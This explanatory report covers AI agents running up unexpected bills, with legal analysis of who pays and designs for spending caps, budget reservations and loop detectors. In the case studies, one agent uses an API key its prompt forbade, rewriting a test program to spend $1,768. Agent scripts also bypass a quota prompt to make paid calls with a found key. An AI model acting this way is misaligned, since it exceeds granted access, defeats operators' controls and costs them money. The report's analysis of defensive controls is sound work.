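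This was unapproved spending but probably not a runaway. The scripts worked through a finite set of files and by default allowed three attempts.

### Refills and a forbidden key

In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked a usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. The account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out, so Jenkins had approved the spending in advance without setting a total. Many of Maxio's staff have limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit. He blamed the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, but also admitted to encouraging it to pursue approaches that turned out to be useless.

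The size of an automatic refill affects how soon the owner notices the spending. Jenkins's account needed only one charge to buy $1,000, while Albergotti's, which bought $5 at a time, would have needed 200, any of which might have caught the owner's attention.

Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, told its agents in their prompt not to use a certain API key, but one used it anyway and spent $1,768 overnight. The company was testing agents on simulated customer-service tasks, using a subscription it already paid for. When the agent ran into an obstacle, it found the key in a local settings file and rewrote the test program to call the same models with it. Five runs, including this one, cost $4,167 in total.

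Improvado reports that 161 scripts shared the key, which had no spending cap or alert. Daily spending fell from about $278 to under $2 after the key was removed from the agents' environment. The end of the tests could explain much of this drop, since the tests made up 94% of that month's spending on the key.

This account comes from a vendor, Improvado, in an article promoting its own agents and their "enforced spend limits". The article includes no invoice or log and doesn't name the agent or the obstacle. Still, the story is embarrassing for Improvado, and the mechanism closely resembles the better documented Codex case.

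### What counts as authority in law

People also spend money on each other's behalf, so the law already distinguishes being able to spend from being permitted to. Someone who buys stock for a shop has actual authority if the owner has granted it, expressly or by implication. A buyer who exceeds the owner's instructions can still bind the owner if the owner's words or conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the purchase was approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this ostensible authority, and American lawyers usually call it apparent authority. Owners who don't want to pay typically argue that the buyer wasn't acting for them or exceeded the limits they had set.

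*Agentic AI Part II*, an article by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, applies these ideas to AI agents. A command or a setting could be evidence of express authority. An owner who has repeatedly let an agent do a certain kind of task may have given it implied authority to continue. Knowingly keeping the benefits of an unauthorised act may also count as approving it afterwards. If the Codex user kept the finished image analysis, OpenAI could argue that the user had approved the purchase.

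The comparison with a human buyer is imperfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model has no legal personality and can't consent to act for anyone. US law on electronic contracts partly avoids this problem. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted a model law under which a program can probably make a binding purchase for someone who hasn't reviewed the purchase. Individuals may be able to cancel if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and a seller can't remove this right through its terms. This right seems a poor fit for a company's token bill, because it protects individuals and used tokens can't be returned.

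### The operator left the key within reach

The operator, the owner who runs the agent, is the obvious person to charge. They chose to use the agent, gave it a goal and left it a working key, and they could easily have removed the key or capped its spending. If losses should fall on whoever can most easily prevent them, the operator should pay. One participant in the Codex thread compared the user to someone who asks for their dishes to be washed and leaves the house key under the rug.

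The providers' standard contracts agree. The table compares AWS's contract (2026), OpenAI's business contract (May 2025) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic has separate terms for API keys.

| Contract | What the customer answers for | Most the provider can normally owe |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | All activity in the account, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it | 12 months' payments for the service involved |
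| OpenAI, business | All activity under the account | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, consumer | All actions Claude takes for the user | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |

None of these ceilings limits what the customer owes for usage. AWS also treats customers as having taken any action they "permit, assist or facilitate", which would cover most of what an agent does with a key its owner gave it. Anthropic's terms warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its agentic features do and for transactions made on the users' behalf. That version came after the July case, so it can't have been the basis for refusing a refund then.

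US payment law also tends to favour charging the operator. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from another law firm, explains that when consumers give an agent their bank credentials, the law presumes they authorised its transfers, even those beyond what they intended. Credit card customers can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. That right wouldn't have helped the Codex user much, because the agent used a key, not the card, and the card payments came from the account's automatic refills.

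The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, similarly tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an AI agent's dealings with customers just as they are for an employee's, even if somebody else designed or provides the agent. This protects customers, but it doesn't settle whether the business can recover its own losses from the agent's maker.

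The argument for charging the operator is weaker when the operator had no reason to expect the expense. The Codex user would have had to realise that the agent might search the project for a key and write its own software to use it before they could forbid the API. Leaving a key where an agent can find it doesn't give the agent permission to spend money with it. Improvado has less of an excuse, because it foresaw the danger but still left the key within reach, with no cap or alert. Professional programmers can reasonably be expected to keep keys away from agents, but a beginner who follows a product's default setup may not know that the key is there.

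### The maker's product chose the paid route

OpenAI's product sent the Codex user's files to the API without any person deciding to send them. OpenAI could change that behaviour for all customers at once, while each operator has to discover the danger separately. If makers had to pay such bills, they would have a strong reason to prevent them. Shapira and colleagues cite legal scholars who make this argument and propose two routes to liability. Product liability would cover a defective design, and unjust enrichment would make a company give up profits it had earned unfairly at someone else's expense.

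Neither product liability law nor a claim for unjust enrichment is an easy way to get a refund. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, covers software and can make a producer liable without proof of negligence. But it mainly concerns injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it probably doesn't cover an unwanted bill alone. A claim for unjust enrichment might recover only the provider's profit on the tokens, not their full price.

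*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) offers another argument, based on loyalty. It describes a shopping agent whose platform tells it to favour certain sellers even when they cost more. Such an agent works partly for the platform, at the user's expense. An agent that steered its owner from a flat-rate subscription to its maker's metered service would raise the same concern. But the Codex scripts could also buy from Google, OpenAI's competitor, so a deliberate sales tactic is an unlikely explanation. The user also considered and rejected it.

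Makers can reply that customers want agents to find ways around obstacles. When one method of connecting to GitHub fails, for example, Codex may try another, and a participant in the thread called this really useful. The API route differed mainly in costing money. The web application also used the key in its normal work, so the agent had some reason to think the key was available. Making OpenAI pay for every such choice would give operators less reason to protect their keys and probably make agents stop and ask much more often.

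That reply works less well for Improvado's agent, which was explicitly told not to use the key. Goodwin considers disputes between users and the makers of payment agents unresolved, especially over details the instructions don't mention. In one of its examples, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The Codex user's brief similarly didn't mention the API. Improvado's prompt did mention the key, so Improvado would have a stronger complaint against whoever made its agent.

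Participants in the Codex thread suggested that the agent ask before moving from a subscription to paid API use, and that each approval cover a fixed amount. The user replied that Codex already offers a choice when the quota runs out, but the scripts bypassed it. A better approval screen would therefore have to appear before the agent runs a script with access to an API key.

A recent court decision gives the makers of AI agents some support. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. On 4 August, a US appeals court found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The assistant ran on the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Codex's scripts also ran on the user's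 machine, but they called OpenAI's servers.

The Ninth Circuit's decision does not establish that users must pay for everything their agents buy. The case concerned an anti-hacking law rather than an unwanted bill, and the court lifted a temporary ban without deciding the whole dispute. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including negligence and similar wrongs.

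### The platform called it a limit

The Codex user had set a $600 limit, but OpenAI charged $812.47. A customer who sets a spending limit reasonably expects spending to stop there, and may give an agent more freedom because of it. If the limit fails, the platform should pay the excess, because the failure of its own control caused it.

This argument covers only part of the agent's bill. Even a perfect $600 limit would have saved $212.47, and the user and the maker would still have disputed who should pay for the remaining $241 or so of the agent's spending.

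It also depends on which setting the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which only sends a message, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. To set a hard limit, the customer has to enter an amount and turn on "Enforce a hard limit". Spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit, according to the documentation. The user doesn't say whether this setting was on, or whether it was available in July.

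Customers' reports make it plausible that the Codex user's $600 was only a threshold for an alert. In another forum thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reports that a project with a $1,000 cap had reached $1,800 and that the controls for changing the cap had disappeared. Other participants disagree about whether the old caps had worked recently. Some remember requests failing soon after a project passed its cap, while one says OpenAI had removed hard limits about a year before. *Project limits not being respected* also includes a complaint that OpenAI silently turned budget limits into notifications.

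OpenAI promises in its business contract that its services will work substantially as documented. If the user had turned on a hard limit, the contract would support a claim for most of the $212, because a 35% overshoot is more than a slight deviation. If not, the user would have to argue that the word "limit" was misleading.

The best argument for a soft limit is that a hard one can do more damage than the bill. The Codex user's application relied on the same key as the scripts, so a hard stop could have taken it offline for the rest of July. A business may prefer an unexpected $212 charge to being unable to serve its customers for 12 days. But that is a reason to let customers choose between the two kinds of limit, and to label them clearly.

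The platform has less of an excuse when an account is prepaid. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), a reposted complaint from OpenAI's forum, a software engineer says that an OpenClaw agent used up $5 of credit and kept spending until the account was $563.88 in debt. The engineer blames a delay in updating the balance. This is one customer's report, but if it is accurate, the platform allowed spending of more than 100 times the prepaid amount.

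### What providers refunded

Kelly relays the DN42 operator's account that AWS cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. The operator had argued that a human shouldn't have to pay for the agent's mistake, but nothing suggests that AWS accepted this reasoning. AWS's contract holds customers responsible for activity they didn't authorise.

AWS is known to forgive some accidental charges. University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* explains how to request a refund for a large, unexpected overrun, typically in the thousands of dollars. In an undated post on the Indie Hackers forum, Michael describes getting $912.62 back for charges from a logging service. The refund was a conditional favour rather than an admission of fault by AWS. Staff first asked Michael to find the cause and shut down the services responsible, and they approved the refund two days after Michael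 confirmed having disabled or reduced the logging.

The Codex user, by contrast, received no compensation. In its first reply, OpenAI confirmed that API calls from an agent's scripts count as paid usage and asked for invoice numbers and example request IDs. The user had no IDs because request logging had been off. Before the user could send the invoices, a support specialist closed the case, citing the terms of use. Google refused a refund for the Gemini charges on the same grounds.

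The user applied to OpenAI again, this time with the usage records, five invoices and excerpts from the transcript, but couldn't get a person to respond. After the forum post appeared, an OpenAI employee apologised and said the team had replied to the case and was reviewing it. OpenAI then closed the thread. The outcome isn't public, so OpenAI's refusal may not have been final.

Refusing was easy because of the contracts. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), all sales are final and credits aren't refundable except where the law requires it. Its business agreement has a similar rule for fees, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Business customers have thirty days to dispute an invoice, and unresolved disputes go to arbitration instead of court. Arbitration rarely produces a public precedent, which may be one reason there is so little law on agents' bills.

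These cases don't show that AWS is generally more generous. Customers are more likely to post about unusually good or bad results, and Google forgave Milkie Way's much larger bill in 2020. The DN42 servers also produced nothing useful, while the Codex scripts did some of the work the user wanted. That could make a refund harder to justify in the Codex case, although no provider has given this as its reason.

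Records can only partly help an operator challenge a bill. Fortune (2026) notes that investigators can match records from several companies to trace an agent's purchase and still lack evidence that its user authorised it. The Codex user could prove which key was billed for the calls and which scripts made them, but had no instruction that ruled them out. An instruction such as "use no paid services" didn't stop Improvado's agent, but it would be useful evidence in a dispute with the agent's maker. It probably wouldn't help against AWS, whose terms make authorisation irrelevant.

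## Caps, timeouts and loop detectors

Refunds depend largely on a provider's goodwill, so owners need controls that end a runaway before the bill gets large. Such a control must stop the run rather than just report it, and it must cover the whole feedback path. Many common controls don't do both.

### The $30,000 Bedrock bill

Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026) describes a customer who ran a few experiments with Claude models in April 2026 on Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models from Anthropic and other companies. The customer had set Cost Anomaly Detection, an AWS feature that looks for unusual spending, to send an alert if the cost of any AWS service jumped by at least $100 and 40%. No alert came. After thirty days the customer owed $30,141.33 for Bedrock and $675.07 for other AWS services, and had used up $8,026.54 of promotional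 credit.

The detector had never covered Claude charges, because AWS bills for Claude through its Marketplace, where it sells other companies' products. AWS warned in its guide to anomaly detection that the feature excluded Marketplace charges, and told customers to use an ordinary budget for them instead. On 19 August, AWS (2026) added Claude and other outside models to the detector.

Even with that gap closed, the feature only sends alerts. The customer spent about $1,000 a day on average, so an alert on the second day could have saved most of the money if someone had acted on it. But the detector needs ten days of history before it can evaluate a service that is new to the account. If this customer was new to Bedrock, it would have spent about $10,000 before the first possible alert.

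Finout, which sells software for managing cloud costs, doesn't name the customer, and no account from the customer has been found. AWS's guide confirms that the detector ignored such charges, so it's easy to believe that it sent no alert, but Finout is the only source for the amounts. The article mentions only "experiments", so the bill may have come from heavy use and not from a loop.

Alerts can also be wrong. beSharp's *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool* describes a $100 budget alarm that first went off at $56,265.59. Agents being tested on Bedrock had used about $47 worth of tokens, but a fault at AWS had multiplied the charge by 1,000, and the charges had taken a week to appear. An automatic shutdown linked to this alarm would have ended a harmless experiment, and in a real runaway it would have come a week late. AWS corrected the bill after receiving token counts from the agent's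 own software. Every model response includes a token count, so a harness can keep its own total without waiting for the bill.

### Step caps

A step cap is a counter in the harness that ends a run after a set number of steps. Most agent frameworks offer one. Hou and colleagues list LangChain's "max_iterations", LangGraph's recursion limit, CrewAI's "max_iter" and the "max_turns" setting in OpenAI's kit, which ends the run with an error. LangChain warns that turning off its cap may cause an infinite loop. Anthropic's kit has no cap unless the programmer sets one.

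A step cap works immediately because it needs no billing data, and the model can't override it. But the number of steps is a poor guide to their cost. The example code in *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a CodeReport Global tutorial, allows 40 steps by default. With the growing history priced earlier, the input for 40 steps on Fable 5.2 costs $15.68 at full price. If the agent reads a 125,000-token PDF in the first step, the input costs $54.68. If each step sends 100 paid requests at the accounting agent's average of $3.33 per request, the requests alone cost $13,320.

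The tutorial therefore also limits the number of calls to each tool. A tool's limit can be much lower than the step cap, because an agent may need to read hundreds of files but export a database only once.

Caps may also fail to cover a loop. Hou and colleagues note that programmers may leave a cap out, set it too high, or put it outside the path that repeats. In the last case, a reviewer can find a limit in the code, but the loop runs past it.

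### Timeouts

A timeout ends a run, or a single call, after a set time. It stops a tool call that hangs, which a step cap can't do because the step count doesn't rise while the agent waits for a result.

Elapsed time is no better than step count as a measure of spending. The tutorial's default timeout is 120 seconds, in which the accounting agent would have spent about $1,667. A timeout also has to suit the same job as the step cap. The test-fixing agent took 30 seconds per step, so a 120-second timeout would have stopped it on its fourth step, long before it reached its 40-step cap.

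A timeout may also leave work running. When a harness stops waiting for a model's response, the provider may still finish the response and charge for it. If the harness then resends the request, the timeout has caused a retry loop. A timeout on the agent also doesn't stop programs the agent has started, such as the Codex user's scripts, unless the harness tracks them and shuts them down too.

### Budgets and parallel calls

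A budget in dollars avoids having to convert steps or minutes into money. The harness multiplies the token counts in each response by their prices, adds the cost of any paid tools, and stops the agent when the running total reaches the budget.

The timing of the check affects whether a cap can prevent overspending. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, describes a test of a one-cent ceiling in which the two runs stopped only after their estimated use had reached about 48 cents and 40 cents. The software compared the ceiling with what the agent had already spent, so it detected the excess too late to prevent it. Bartak's test plan had wrongly called this a reservation. The amounts were estimates of subscription use, so the excess wasn't billed, but the same design would also overshoot with paid calls.

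An agent that makes one call at a time can overshoot its budget by the cost of one call, but parallel calls can make the overshoot many times larger. Suppose an agent has spent $4.00 of a $5 budget and wants to start ten subagents at once on Fable 5.2. Each begins with one call that has 50,000 tokens of input, which cost 40 cents, and may produce up to 10,000 tokens of output, which would cost another 40 cents. The harness checks the total before each call and finds $4.00 every time, because it hasn't yet added the cost of any of the new calls, so it allows all ten. If each call produces 4,000 tokens of output, it costs 56 cents, and the total comes to $9.60.

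The solution is to set money aside before each call, much as a hotel blocks an amount on a guest's card at check-in. Let B be the budget, S the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for calls in progress, and w the most that the new call could cost. The harness allows the call only if

**S + R + w ≤ B**

It then works as follows:

1. Work out w from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output.
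2. If the call fits, add w to R and send it. Otherwise, make it wait or refuse it.
3. When the response arrives, subtract w from R and add the actual cost to S.

In the example, the first call reserves 80 cents, which brings the total to $4.80. The second call would bring the total to $5.60, so it has to wait. When the first call finishes, the harness replaces the reservation with the actual cost of 56 cents, which lowers the total to $4.56. The second call still doesn't fit, because it might cost 80 cents and only 44 remain. The harness can stop here or limit the call's output to 1,000 tokens, so that it costs at most 44 cents. With a budget of $12, all ten calls could have started together.

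Checking the budget and making the reservation have to be a single operation that no other call can interrupt. If two calls read $4.00 before either records its reservation, both go ahead and the original problem returns. If a call times out, the harness should keep its reservation until it can confirm what the provider charged.

Reservations can be far larger than necessary when caching works. Step 400 of the long run costs about 18 cents if its history is in the cache and $8.08 if the cache has expired. A strict harness has to reserve the $8.08, so an agent with $5 left would stop even though the step would probably cost 18 cents. If the harness reserves only the cached price, the budget is no longer a firm limit. A reasonable compromise is to reserve the cached price only if the previous call was recent, and to accept that one call may cost far more than was reserved.

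The method also needs a known maximum cost. A web search has a fixed price and a model response has a maximum length, but a rented server can run indefinitely, so the harness can reserve an amount for one only if something will shut it down at a fixed time. Some providers already handle tokens-per-minute quotas this way, reserving the maximum output when a request starts and returning what it didn't use.

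### Which provider limits stop use

A limit set at the provider covers calls that the harness does not track, including those made by an agent's scripts. But these limits have not always stopped requests. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects in May 2024, it stated on its settings page that it would reject requests over the cap, and Willison (2024) welcomed the change because a public demo could no longer bankrupt its author. A later description of the setting, quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, called it a soft threshold and said that requests would continue. In another thread, *How monthly usage limit works?*, a user with a $20 hard limit received an email saying that OpenAI would now reject requests, but the month's usage had already reached almost $90 and requests were still going through.

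According to Torii, which sells subscription-management software, OpenAI brought hard spending limits back to its API on 22 July 2026. The $453 Codex session was three days earlier, so the $600 limit that failed was very probably only an alert. AWS, Anthropic and Google also added spending controls that summer.

By late 2026 the main providers all offered some limit that stops use, though customers usually had to set it themselves. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral's *Usage limits* both describe monthly limits after which requests fail. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announced a similar cap in AI Studio, its site for developers. Google's cap takes about ten minutes to stop requests once it is reached, and the customer pays for any use in the meantime, which would come to more than $8,000 at the accounting agent's rate of spending.

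InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google Cloud released its separate cap to all customers in November. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap covers one service in one project and only four services are eligible. AWS's new limit covers a whole project, but AWS is still releasing it to a limited number of customers.

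| Control | At the limit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a message | Stops nothing |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses requests | Off until the customer turns it on |
| Anthropic spend limit | Refuses requests | Covers only Anthropic's charges |
| Mistral workspace limit | Refuses requests | Covers one workspace |
| Google AI Studio cap | Stops the Gemini API | Takes about ten minutes |
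| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses one service in one project | Rented machines and storage keep charging |
| AWS spend limit | Pauses a whole project | Few customers have it |
| AWS anomaly detection | Sends a message | Stops nothing, and can be a day late |

A cap on one service can still stop a loop that runs through that service. Google's caps cover Cloud Run, where Milkie Way's program ran, but not the Firebase database that accounted for $69,600 of its $72,000 bill. At most about $2,400 of the bill came from Cloud Run, or $1 for every $29 of database reads. The program would therefore have reached a $7 cap on Cloud Run after at least $200 of reads, and would have kept reading until the cap took effect. The bill would have far exceeded $7, but a startup could survive it.

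The providers also differ on who pays for the overshoot. Google bills the customer for it. AWS promises that the bill won't exceed the chosen limit, and its guide mentions "usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS absorbs the excess.

The lowest spending limit AWS lets a customer set is $20 or AWS's estimate of likely spending, whichever is higher. A high bill in the previous month raises that estimate, so an owner who has just had a runaway may be unable to set a low limit for the following month. If the owner takes no action within 90 days of a pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

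AWS also offers an optional control that pauses the most expensive resources about four days before spending would reach the limit. Pausing some resources means deleting them. AWS terminates rented servers after saving copies of their disks. For a customized model running on reserved capacity, it deletes the capacity and the model's weights, so the customer has to train the model again. An agent that overspends on one service could therefore cause its owner to lose a server or a trained model on another.

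Another weakness of monthly limits is that they reset. OpenAI refuses requests over a hard limit with code 429, which it also uses for ordinary rate limits. A harness that checks only this code will back off and keep retrying, and the loop can start spending again on the first of the month. The refusal also includes a more specific error code, which the harness can use to recognise a spending limit and end the run. Google's caps also lift automatically each month. If somebody lifts one manually to restore service, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount.

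Companies can also add their own limit to the provider's by sending all requests through a gateway, a program that forwards them and counts their tokens. Anthropic has one with a cap for each developer, but it blocks requests only after the developer has passed the cap, so parallel calls can overshoot it. In *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, Bertram (2026) puts a token cap in a gateway on Microsoft's cloud, then adds step caps to the agent's code and a circuit breaker to each tool.

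A gateway counts only the requests that pass through it, so the provider's key should be stored in the gateway and nowhere the agent can read. The Codex and Improvado agents both found a working key in a settings file. If the file had held only a gateway key with its own cap, their scripts would have hit that cap.

InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account, with a policy that blocks it from renting large servers. The block applies before the purchase, so billing lag doesn't matter. This policy would have stopped the DN42 agent from renting its five machines, though an agent could still run up a large bill by renting many small servers.

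### Prepaid credit

Prepaid credit is not a hard cap if the account reloads automatically, because an account that starts with $10 can then spend more than $10. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* says that automatic reloading is on by default when a new API account is set up, so the account buys more credit whenever its balance runs low. The customer can turn this off or set an optional monthly maximum for reloads.

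Requests may also continue for a while after the credit runs out. The balance then becomes negative, and OpenAI deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase. OpenAI tells customers not to rely on the balance as an instant cutoff. The engineer with the $563.88 debt on a $5 account complained about this delay.

A provider can choose to bear that cost itself. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also lets a balance fall below zero but won't collect the difference, according to a reply in *API Billing behaviour*, a thread on its forum. A customer there who turns off reloading therefore has something close to a true cap. But it covers only that provider, and an agent with a key for another one can keep spending there.

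### How a loop detector works

Spending limits let a useless loop use up its whole allowance. A loop detector tries to stop it sooner by comparing the agent's recent steps. A simple version does the following after each step:

1. Save the tool's name, its arguments and its result, leaving out details that always change, such as the time.
2. Compare this record with the records of the last 20 steps and count the matches.
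3. At three matches, tell the model that it is repeating itself.
4. At five matches, stop the run and notify the owner.

The 20-step window catches an agent that alternates between two commands, which a detector that compared only consecutive steps would miss. Comparing results as well as actions prevents some false alarms. An agent that runs the same tests after every edit repeats its action, but the records don't match as long as the number of failures keeps changing.

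Exact matching fails when the agent rewords each attempt, so some detectors measure similarity instead. One common measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined. Two attempts by the agent with the expired password, "upload report.pdf to the server with curl" and "copy report.pdf to the server with scp", share five of nine words, which gives a similarity of 0.56. A detector that treated anything above 0.5 as a repeat would catch them.

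That threshold would also stop useful work, such as translating a manual one page at a time. "Translate page 12 of manual.pdf into French" and "translate page 13 of manual.pdf into French" share six of their eight distinct words, a similarity of 0.75. The useful actions resemble each other more than the useless ones do, so no threshold on action similarity can separate them. Comparing results works better here, because each page produces a different translation, while every upload produces the same "access denied".

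Comparing results doesn't always catch a loop either. CodeReport Global points out that a detector of duplicate calls won't stop ten different searches. An agent looking for a document that doesn't exist can try new search terms every time and get a new list of irrelevant pages. Neither the actions nor the results repeat, but the agent gets no closer to an answer. To catch this loop, the harness would need some measure of progress, such as the number of questions the agent has answered.

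The opposite mistake is to stop an agent that is only waiting. An agent that checks an hour-long job every five minutes gets the result "still running" up to eleven times before the job finishes. The action and the result are identical each time, so the detector above would stop the run about halfway through. Exempting status checks would also exempt the Codex agent at Relux Works that checked its subagents 173 times in 48 minutes. A better rule allows repeated checks only if the harness enforces a minimum wait between them.

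Other detectors look for unusual amounts of activity instead of repetition. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests collecting two to four weeks of normal data, then setting alarms for when token use reaches five times the session average or tool calls reach three times their normal rate. The tool-call alarm suits sudden bursts like the accounting agent's. Whether the token alarm catches a steady loop depends on what "session average" means. If it means the average tokens per call so far in the same run, a steady loop will never set off the alarm. At step 400 of the long run, a call has 808,000 tokens of input, less than twice the average so far of 409,000. If it means the average total for a whole run, the alarm would catch the loop but would also go off during some legitimate long tasks.

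### Limits outside the model and budgets inside it

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should stop at a fixed amount unless the customer ticks a box to remove the cap. A warning email doesn't help a customer who is asleep. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want a budget to break their applications, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. A business with paying customers can still remove the cap, but the default matters most for beginners, who don't know they need a cap.

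There are good reasons to put such limits outside the model. A looping model has already failed to recognise that it should stop, so it is a poor choice for enforcing the budget. A model can also disregard its instructions, as Improvado's agent did when it used a key that its prompt had told it not to use. And if a malicious tool convinces a model that more spending is necessary, a counter outside the model still enforces the limit.

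The best reason to show the model its budget is that a counter doesn't measure the value of the work. An agent told that it has ten steps left can save its files, record what it has tried and skip an optional check. If it isn't told, the harness may stop it halfway through an edit. Willison also hopes that agents will steer inexperienced users towards services with hard caps, which requires a model that takes cost into account before it spends anything.

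The experiments described earlier partly support this view. The models that Lin and colleagues tested recognised many failing runs early, but were still too optimistic even when shown a summary of their usage. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they can't show whether an agent would work differently if it watched its budget during a run. TokenCast saved tokens by forecasting costs in a separate program, so the judgment doesn't have to come from the model doing the work.

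Zhang and colleagues' harness combines the two approaches by releasing extra money only after checking for real progress. Compared with a fixed cap, it slightly raised the average cost per task but cut the cost per completed task from about 18 cents to about 12, because the agent abandoned less half-finished work. Because the harness verified the progress, a model that overestimated its progress couldn't extend its own budget. The test covered only one model on 24 tasks, and many tasks have no comparable way to verify progress.

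A sensible design combines a hard limit in the harness or at the provider with a smaller budget that the model can see. The harness should probably mention the budget only a few times, such as when half and then a fifth remains. In Serval's tests, adding text before every message, even relevant text, made a small model lose its running count.

### What caps cost in unfinished work

The right cap depends on how many runs would succeed if allowed past it and how many would never finish. Suppose that of 1,000 runs like the one priced earlier, 975 finish within 100 steps, 18 need between 100 and 200, two need between 200 and 400, and five never finish. With a working cache, a run's input costs $4.22 for 100 steps, $12.36 for 200 and $40.64 for 400.

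| Change to the cap | Extra tasks finished | Extra cost at most | Cost per extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 200 steps | 18 | $203.50 | $11.31 |
| From 200 to 400 steps | 2 | $197.96 | $98.98 |

If a finished task is worth $50 to the owner, the first increase is clearly worthwhile but the second isn't, because it costs about the same in total and lets far fewer additional tasks finish. Owners can do this calculation with their own logs, but they first have to let some runs continue past the current cap to see how many finish.

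Stopping runs on a model's judgment also loses some that would have succeeded. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs fail and each costs $4.22. With GPT-5.2 Instant, the rule that Lin and colleagues tested would save 64.1% of the tokens on those failures, or about $1,080. Across the models, the rule lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, or 16 to 42 runs in this example. The owner would save between $26 and $68 for each success lost, which is worthwhile when the agent is sorting email but not when it is fixing a fault that keeps customers from paying.

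A cap wastes much less if the harness pauses the run and saves its history instead of discarding it. The owner can then read the last few steps and decide whether to continue. If the cache has expired by then, writing the 210,000-token history to it again at step 101 costs $2.10, about half as much as repeating the first 100 steps. The review also takes a person's time, which may cost more than the tokens for a short task.
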